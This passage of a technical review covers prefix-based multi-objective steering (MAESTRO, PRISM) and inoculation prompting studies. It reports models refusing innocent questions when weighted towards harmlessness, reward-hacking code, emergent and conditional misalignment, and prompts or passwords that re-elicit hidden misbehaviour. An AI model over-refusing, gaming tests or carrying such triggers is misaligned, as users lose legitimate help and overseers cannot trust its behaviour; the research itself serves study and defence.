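MAESTRO has the largest lead at the worst setting, as its design would suggest. On a summarisation task, its lead in hypervolume almost disappeared (1.478 against 1.470 for Bone Soups). The two objectives, a good summary and a faithful one, hardly conflict. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical replies at every setting, since a model can't learn a trade-off that is absent from its reward models.

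The comparison does not include MOC, so we don't know whether MOC's penalty or MAESTRO's choice of settings has the larger effect. Without its penalty, MOC also used weighted reward alone, and its tau fell to 0.56. The two studies used different models and prefixes, which might explain why MAESTRO did well without a penalty.

Users may not know which weights suit a question, so Liu and colleagues train a small network to predict them. For each question, they score the reply people preferred with the different reward models, convert the scores into weights with a softmax, and train the network to predict these weights from the question. The method assumes that a high score on an objective means people cared about it, but that reward model may just tend to give high scores.

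### Settings and objectives not seen in training

He and colleagues also tested MOC on four random groups of settings not used in training. Tau was 1.00 in every group for both pairs of objectives, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for Rewards-in-Context, and MOC's hypervolume was higher each time. But with two objectives and training settings 0.1 apart, every new setting is within 0.05 of one used in training. He and colleagues note that this tests interpolation, because training included both extremes.

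In a harder test, Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only its prefix, to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse, with a model trained on humour and helpfulness. Each model covered most of the trade-off curve for the pair it had not been trained on. Before this training, the same prefixes moved the model's scores over a range only a fifth to a quarter as wide.

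This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can learn to follow stated weights in general, but it has two weaknesses. Helpfulness was in both pairs, so only one objective was new. The models may also have partly learned to vary the length of their replies, which would work for both pairs because refusals are short and the humour reward favours short, casual replies over long explanations.

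The test also compares a model trained to respond to prefixes with an ordinary one given written instructions. The ordinary model was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on sample replies. A current model with extensive instruction training might follow "Be 80% harmless" much better. Lee and colleagues could not get Llama 2 7B to vary its replies across the settings with MO-ODPO, an earlier method that also writes the weights into the prompt, although the original work had succeeded with a larger model. They suspect the result depends mainly on how steerable the model already is.

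MAESTRO stayed ahead when new reward models rescored the replies, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. The rescoring also showed that the original harmlessness reward model had rewarded needless refusals, which the new one penalised. On a second assistant dataset, models set mostly to harmlessness refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" Every method had this problem, because a prefix that asks for harmlessness steers the model towards whatever the training reward model scores as harmless.

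### PRISM: one trained prefix per reward

All these methods combine the rewards before each update, so conflicting objectives compete for the same change in the weights. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, propose training a separate policy for each reward and combining the policies when generating text. Their method, PRISM, is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of user ratings.

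Separate models would be expensive, so PRISM uses a single language model with several soft prompts. Each reward has its own "positive" prefix, trained to produce replies that score well on it. A single "negative" prefix is trained to produce replies that fail on at least one reward. The prefix vectors come after the user's question and before the reply, as in Li and Liang's infix-tuning, so they can't change how the model processes the question.

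For each question, the model writes four replies. PRISM calculates a reply's advantage on each reward by subtracting the average of the four replies' rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. A positive prefix learns to favour replies with a high advantage on its own reward. For the negative prefix, PRISM converts each of a reply's advantages to a number between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean, which falls sharply if any of them is low. For example, the numbers 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The lower a reply's geometric mean, the more the negative prefix learns to produce such a reply.

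Updates for the positive prefixes also train a rank-32 LoRA on the model, which all the prefixes share. Updates for the negative prefix change only its own vectors, to avoid training the shared weights to produce bad replies.

### Why the policies multiply

The rule for combining the policies comes from the same kind of objective as before. Let $\alpha_k$ be the weight on reward $R_k$, and let $\psi$ now be a penalty that is large whenever any reward is low, with weight $\gamma$. The reference policy is $\mu$, and $\eta$ sets how far the new policy may move from it. The goal is

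$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k R_k(o) - \gamma\,\psi(o)\Big] - \frac{1}{\eta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu), \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1 .$$

As before, the solution multiplies each reply's reference probability by an exponential:

$$\pi^*(o) \propto \mu(o)\, \exp\Big(\eta \sum_k \alpha_k R_k(o) - \eta\gamma\,\psi(o)\Big).$$

The condition on the weights now becomes useful. Because $\sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$, we can write $\mu$ as $\prod_k \mu^{\alpha_k} / \mu^{\gamma}$ and give each reward its own share:

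$$\pi^*(o) \propto \frac{\prod_k \big[\mu(o)\,e^{\eta R_k(o)}\big]^{\alpha_k}}{\big[\mu(o)\,e^{\eta \psi(o)}\big]^{\gamma}} .$$

Apart from rescaling, each bracket in the numerator is the best policy for one reward alone, $\pi_k^+$, and the bracket in the denominator is the best policy for failing, $\pi^-$. The combined policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(o) \propto \frac{\prod_k \pi_k^+(o)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(o)^{\gamma}} .$$

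Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. At each step, PRISM runs the model once with each prefix and adds up the resulting logits for the next token:

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k - \gamma z^- .$$

The weights appear only in this last formula, so a user can change them without any retraining.

Two steps in this argument are approximate. The derivation applies to whole replies, but PRISM rescales the probabilities after every token, by an amount that depends on the text so far, so the result is generally not the exact product of the policies. The derivation also assumes that all the policies start from the same reference. In training, this reference is the current combined policy, which depends on a choice of weights, so the prefixes are not completely independent of the weights used in training.

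### One token, step by step

Suppose someone asks a tool-using model to buy two cinema tickets. PRISM has three positive prefixes, for correctness, format and length of reasoning. The next token determines whether the model calls a purchasing tool ("Buy"), looks up show times ("Get") or apologises ("Sorry"). The logits below are invented, but the weights are ones Liang and colleagues tested.

| Prefix | Weight | Buy | Get | Sorry |
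|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Format | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Length | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Failures | −0.05 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Combined logit | | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| Probability | | 55% | 37% | 9% |

For "Buy", the sum is $0.55 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 - 0.05 \times 0 = 1.90$. The weights add up to one, as the derivation requires. Removing the failure prefix would only raise the probability of "Sorry" from 9% to 10%.

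If we swap the weights on correctness and format, the combined logits become 1.30, 1.80 and 0.05, and "Get" is the most likely token, with a probability of 56%. Liang and colleagues give a real example of the same effect. When asked for two tickets to *After the Wedding*, the model called the purchasing tool if correctness had the largest weight, and the tool for show times if format or length did.

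### What PRISM gains

The main experiments compare PRISM with three ways of merging the rewards during training: adding them, multiplying them, and GDPO, which puts the advantages on a common scale before adding them. The science test used one reward for choosing the correct answer and another for following the required format. The table gives percentages on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions.

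| Model | Measure | Before training | Best merged-reward score | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Format | 0.0 | 27.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.7 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Format | 37.3 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct | 27.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Format | 48.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct | 33.9 | 29.9 | 31.9 |

Most of the improvement is in format. Guessing would get 25% of the answers right, and the larger Qwen model answered fewer questions correctly after training than before.

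PRISM leads by 17.8 points on the DeepSeek model, 8.0 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.6 on the larger one in overall score, which averages results on GPQA and the easier ScienceQA. The 8.0-point lead appears to contain an error, because PRISM's GPQA average is printed as 58.45 but the three scores used to calculate it average 47.62. With the corrected average, the lead is 2.6 points.

On BFCL-v3, a test of calling software tools, Qwen2.5-3B followed the required format in 95.2% of cases with PRISM and 93.8% with GDPO. PRISM scored slightly lower on strict accuracy (36.2% against 36.4%) and slightly higher on lenient accuracy (53.5% against 52.1%). Its accuracy also held up better as the number of rewards rose from one to three, and it came close to its final performance in about half as many training steps. But each step requires more computation because PRISM uses several prefixes to generate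 every reply.

PRISM scored highest on both helpfulness and harmlessness in all three datasets. On Alpaca, its helpfulness score was 3.17, against 3.03 for the best merged-reward method, and its harmlessness score was 3.65, against 3.49. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its leads were only 0.07 and 0.02. Reward models supplied both the training signal and the scores, so a person may not notice these gains.

### How much the prefixes contribute

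The experiments vary the weights only on tool use, in three settings that each give one positive prefix a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25. Each setting did best of the three on the measure it favoured, with 31.53% for correctness, 98.08% for format and an average reasoning length of 108.0 words. In the main experiment on the same part of the benchmark, PRISM scored 31.09% for correctness and 99.33% for format, so extra weight on correctness added less than half a percentage point, and the setting that favoured format did worse on format than the main run. Three similar settings can't show a full trade-off curve, and the experiments include no such test for helpfulness and safety, where users would be most likely to want one.

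In another experiment, all the positive policies shared a single prefix. On tool use, this lowered the format score by 1.2 points, strict accuracy by 1.8 and lenient accuracy by 0.9. Removing the negative prefix lowered scores by 0.4 to 1.5 points. The separate prefixes help, but most of the improvement over the untrained model, whose format score was 16.0%, remains without them. Much of that improvement probably comes from the shared LoRA. PRISM never trains the prefixes alone on a frozen model, so it doesn't show what they could do there. It also tests only models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights.

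Running the model once per prefix added little time in the paper's test. With three rewards, which require four runs per token, a reply took 2.12 seconds, compared with 2.01 for an ordinary model. The runs happen in parallel on eight powerful processors, and a model with 3 billion weights would use little of their capacity. Each prefix still adds computation. On a busy server, one PRISM user would take up four places in a batch, so the slowdown could be much greater.

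Separate output layers avoid most of this extra computation. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives each objective its own output layer and mixes the resulting logits by weight, so the rest of the model runs only once per token. With two objectives, replies took about 13% longer and memory use rose by 7%, or about a gigabyte, which is far more than a few prefix vectors need.

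### Comparison with a separate model for each setting

The most direct way to test whether prefixes can replace separate fine-tunes is to train a new model for every setting and compare each one with the prefixed model. PRISM's baselines are separate models, each trained on one fixed combination of rewards, but PRISM does not have to match a different model at each setting. The preference results for PrefixMemory-Tuning don't test this either, because each model learned a single fixed preference.

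The MOC and MAESTRO studies compare a single model with models trained separately for each setting. He et al. trained a separate Llama 2 7B for each of five settings. Together, these models reached a hypervolume of 9.0 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 10.2 for MOC. For humour and helpfulness, they reached 6.8, compared with 14.2 for MOC. Both the separate models and MOC followed the order of the weights perfectly. MOC's hypervolume comes from eleven settings rather than five, which favours MOC but seems unlikely to explain the twofold difference for humour and helpfulness.

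Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison between MAESTRO and eleven separate models, one trained for each of the same eleven settings. The single MAESTRO model matched or beat them on both assistant datasets. Training took 8.95 GPU hours for MAESTRO and 101.94 for the eleven models, or about 9.3 each. MAESTRO saves compute because it needs only one training run, which uses about as much compute as one separate fine-tune.

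A fully trained separate model should do at least as well as the shared model on the weighted reward for its own setting, because it doesn't have to handle any others. Where the shared model did better, the separate models had probably not reached their best. Each had a single pass through the data, and more training might have put them ahead. The results show that a shared model can keep up with separate ones when each run gets the same amount of training, at least with two objectives, a 7-billion-weight model from 2023, and reward models scoring the outputs.

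## How a prefix used in training shapes behaviour without it

The methods in the previous section train on many prefixes, so the examples show how replies should change with the prefix. Developers also fine-tune models with one fixed prefix, such as a standard system prompt, in front of every example. Those examples show how to reply with the prefix but not without it, so the learned behaviour may appear only when the prefix is present or in other contexts too.

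OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that ChatGPT showed mostly under one system prompt, but also without it. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt, and OpenAI trained the model with a reward for nerdy style that applied only with this prompt. The reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as other responses. Yet during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

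Some of the spread may have come through the training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and points out that reusing a model's replies as training examples can spread a habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used these words even more than GPT-5.4 did.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting tries to keep an unwanted behaviour from spreading. Developers take the training examples that contain the behaviour and add an instruction asking for it, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

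Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on coding solutions that cheat. Suppose a problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, and gives one test: "hello" and "l" should produce "heo". The training solution always returns "heo". This is reward hacking, because the code passes the test without solving the problem. With inoculation, the prompt also tells the model to write code that passes the given test and fails on all other inputs. The solution stays the same, but it does what the prompt asked. After training, the prompt asks only for the function.

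Even when every solution in the training data was a cheat, the model solved more problems correctly after training with two of the four inoculation prompts than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use the language C#, worked much less well.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions without that prefix in English, though still often in capitals.

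A more serious use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues trained with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and greatly reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets, while the model still learned each dataset's narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* replicated the result on three models with 6.9 billion weights, reducing the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

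### Learning less, or learning only behind the prefix

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Fine-tuning changes the weights more when the model gives the training text a low probability, so it changes them less when the prompt already makes the behaviour likely.

Wichers and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows a trait in context $C$. The original model is $M_0$, and $M_s$ is the model after training with the inoculation prompt. $C_0$ is an ordinary context, $C_s$ is the same context with the inoculation prompt, and $T^*$ is the level of the trait in the training data. If training brings the model to $T^*$ under the prompt, and a share $k$ of that change carries over to ordinary contexts, then

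$$T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0) = k\,\big(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\big).$$

Suppose the trait scores 80 in the training data, and the original model scores 10 normally and 70 with the inoculation prompt. With $k = 1$, ordinary training would raise the model's normal score to 80, while inoculated training would raise it only to 20. If the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, the right-hand side is negative, so training reduces the trait. In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project suggests this is how the method really works.

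The formula also predicts when inoculation will harm a trait the developer wants to keep. In one test, Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both playful and brief. Inoculating against brevity preserved nearly all the playfulness. When the training replies were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, because asking for playful replies already makes them more empathetic.

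However, the inoculation prompts worked on Qwen2-7B even though none of them made the untrained model cheat. By this formula with $k = 1$, they should have had no effect. Another possibility is that the model learns the behaviour fully, but only when the training prompt is present, so $k$ is small.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this with irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". These prompts don't elicit the unwanted trait, so they can't make it less surprising. In five of seven setups, training with at least one of them significantly reduced some trait when the prompt was absent. One setup showed no reduction and one was inconclusive. Each condition was run only once. Riché and Warncke think that where inoculation works well, it mostly acts on the trait it targets, but part of inoculation's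 apparent success comes from testing the model in a different context from the one used in training.

### Persona vectors and how far a behaviour spreads

Even if any fixed prefix can confine a behaviour to some extent, some may do so more than others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without instructions, also influences its behaviour under every other persona. Training under a prefix close to this default should therefore change the part that all personas share, and the behaviour should spread. Training under a prefix that evokes a very different persona should have a more local effect.

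In one experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests without a system prompt raised acceptance from 0% to 100%. Adding a system prompt that told the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests lowered acceptance only to 26.2%, although the original model accepted none with the same prompt.

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and reward hacking. They trained a separate LoRA for each combination of model, behaviour and system prompt, using 15 prompts that included a helpful assistant, an amnesiac and a merchant. They then tested each of the 120 fine-tuned models under its own prompt and the others.

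They define the narrowness of a behaviour as its rate under the training prefix minus its average rate under the other prefixes, leaving out any that contain a request for it. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of replies under its training prefix and 10% under the others, the narrowness is 50 percentage points. For short reasoning, they use the percentage reduction in length instead of the rate.

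A persona vector, in this study, is a model's average activation under a given prefix. Zhao and colleagues placed each prefix $s$ in front of $N = 10{,}000$ passages of web text $x_i$ and recorded the activation $h_\ell$ at the last input token in several middle layers $\ell$. The vector and its distance from the default are

$$\mu_\ell(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(s, x_i), \qquad d(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_0)\big)\Big],$$

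where $s_0$ is the model's usual template without an added system prompt and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. It requires only the original model, so a developer could compute it before any fine-tuning.

Behaviours spread less when the training prefix was further from the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance to rank prefixes, not to estimate how far a given behaviour will spread.

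The link doesn't have to involve personas. One of the prefixes is a string of random tokens, which describes no character, and $d(s)$ may only measure how much a prefix changes the model's processing. Gilg and colleagues' work on persona prompts in an unchanged model is better evidence that a prompted character has its own internal signature.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to locate the learned behaviour by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time. For behaviours that stayed narrow, replacing the activations at the prefix's positions removed more of the effect. For behaviours that spread, replacing those at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are the same under every system prompt, was more effective. In a model trained to cheat under "You are a helpful assistant", replacing the activations at these reply tokens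 in one middle layer reduced cheating from 72% to 46%.

### Earlier training can undo the confinement

A correlation between distance and narrowness could have some other cause, so Zhao and colleagues varied the distance experimentally. In one experiment, they trained models in two stages, without a system prompt and then with one. When only the second stage taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins, it did so in 0.4% of replies under other prompts. When both stages taught the habit, the rate under other prompts was 46.4% after the first stage and 68.0% after the second. The same second-stage training therefore spread the habit much further when the model had already learned it without a system prompt.

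Behaviour also spread somewhat when the two stages taught different behaviours. The narrowness measured for agreeing with users' wrong answers fell from 20.7 points to 7.4 after goblin training.

In a second test, they first trained the model to give its default replies under a particular prefix, using 8,000 pieces of web text, and then taught it the target behaviour under that prefix. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prefix and behaviour. For a "playful mentor" prefix, the distance to the default shrank by 94%, and narrowness dropped from 18.5 points to about zero for reward hacking but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblin mentions. A prefix can therefore be very close to the default and still confine a behaviour well, so something other than this distance must also matter.

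### Unwanted behaviour that returns

A behaviour that appears only with a prefix is still stored in the model's weights. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored.

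That prompt openly asks for malice, but harmless ones can have a similar effect. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) got the same result with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which caused no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

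In another of their experiments, the training data mixed 90 examples containing personal facts that matched Hitler's biography with about 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 examples. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but with the training prompt the rate was close to 100%, far above the 31% that inoculation was meant to fix. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back, though results varied widely between training runs.

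Wording alone is a poor guide to which prompts will bring back misbehaviour. Kwon and colleagues ranked prompts by their similarity to the training prompt, measured either in the text or in the model's activations just before it replied. For misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation with misbehaviour was 0.67 for text and 0.89 for activations. In a test where the unwanted habit was writing in capitals, it was −0.24 for text and 0.90 for activations.

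These results suggest a simpler explanation than a hierarchy of personas. A behaviour may appear in any context where the model's activations are similar enough to those it had in training, which can include the default context. Both studies fit this explanation, but neither tests it directly.

Invented words don't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unwanted behaviour to a "quarantine" token by including the token in system prompts during training. The model was then fine-tuned on risky advice, and it misbehaved under similar prompts that did not contain the token.

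### Wanted skills that disappear

Training with a prefix can also confine behaviour that the developer wants everywhere. Riché and Warncke trained a model on replies that were both French and playful, using a fixed prompt that asked for playfulness. This suppressed both traits when the prompt was absent. Training with thousands of rephrasings of the prompt restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. In most other setups, however, rephrasing also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

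Inoculation can reduce a bad behaviour without replacing it with a good one. Wichers and colleagues reported that it made a small model less likely to agree with wrong answers about greatest common divisors. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested 16 inoculation prompts on the same task. Putting them after the user's message reduced agreement by an average of 20.9 percentage points, but the model rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one in fewer than 0.6% of replies. Otherwise it refused, avoided committing itself, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's answer.

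### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for production models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the technique reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in such training.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples. If it writes them with the inoculation prompt in place, the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour in them, and the model may have less to learn. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on deliberately false trivia answers. When given the training prompt, GPT-4.1 produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time after learning from its own answers and 21.6% after learning from another model's. With harmless variants of the prompt,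 the version trained on its own answers produced no misaligned replies. The advantage of training on a model's own answers also appeared with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

But an instruction to cheat can also help the model find ways to cheat. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a faulty grader, which accepted any program that defined its own test function and ran without an error. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 42% to 55% of replies, depending on the prompt used for testing. Training with an inoculation prompt that explained the loophole still led to cheating in 23% to 45% of replies, and the rate varied a lot between runs.

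### Training examples that separate the contexts

More reliable separation seems to require training that also covers what should happen without the prefix. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for changing the model's default replies. With $f_0$ for the original model and $f_\theta$ for the one in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x) \,\|\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big).$$

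The first term teaches the behaviour under the training prefix, and the second keeps the replies under the default prefix $s_0$ close to the original ones. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared, in per cent. The training prefix was "You are a helpful assistant" in the first four rows and "The session number is 849172." in the last.

| Model and behaviour | No penalty, training prefix | No penalty, other prefixes | Penalty, training prefix | Penalty, other prefixes |
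|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 | 39.4 | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, goblins | 60.1 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking | 87.9 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned answers | 57.1 | 48.8 | 68.8 | 3.3 |

Without the penalty, using a prefix in training did little to confine the behaviour to that prefix, even when it was an arbitrary number that appeared nowhere else. The penalty applies only to the default prefix, but it also reduced the behaviour under prefixes that were not used in training. The reduction was smallest for reward hacking in Llama, which still appeared in about a quarter of replies under other prefixes.

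In the reinforcement-learning experiment, a similar penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every test prompt. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model, applied under the training prefix, eliminated cheating. The model solved more problems with the new penalty (43% to 45%, against 39% to 42%), but the difference is small given the variation between runs.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, provide the contrast through examples instead. They assume that a developer can identify a few training examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These clean examples are 5% of the data, but they are repeated often enough to make up a quarter of training. They appear under varied ordinary prompts, while all other examples get the inoculation prompt. Across six combinations of model and traits, this method reduced the unwanted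 trait under ordinary prompts more than standard inoculation did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait. The selection has to be strict, because mistaking contaminated examples for clean ones substantially increased the unwanted trait.

The model still misbehaved when prompted to. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore also trained models to show the unwanted trait only when the inoculation prompt included a password. Wrong or slightly altered passwords triggered the trait much less, and a server could delete the real password from users' messages.

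Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with a LoRA that already produces the unwanted trait. They keep this LoRA attached but frozen while a second LoRA learns the task, then remove the first. This works even for traits that no prompt can elicit, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher. The simplest version left fewer unexpected triggers than a prompt did, but the version that best preserved wanted traits left more.

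Training on many preference settings provides some of this contrast, but if every training prompt includes a setting, training doesn't directly determine how the model behaves without one. A developer who needs complete separation can instead freeze the model and train a separate prefix for each regime, so that training one prefix doesn't affect the model's behaviour under the others.
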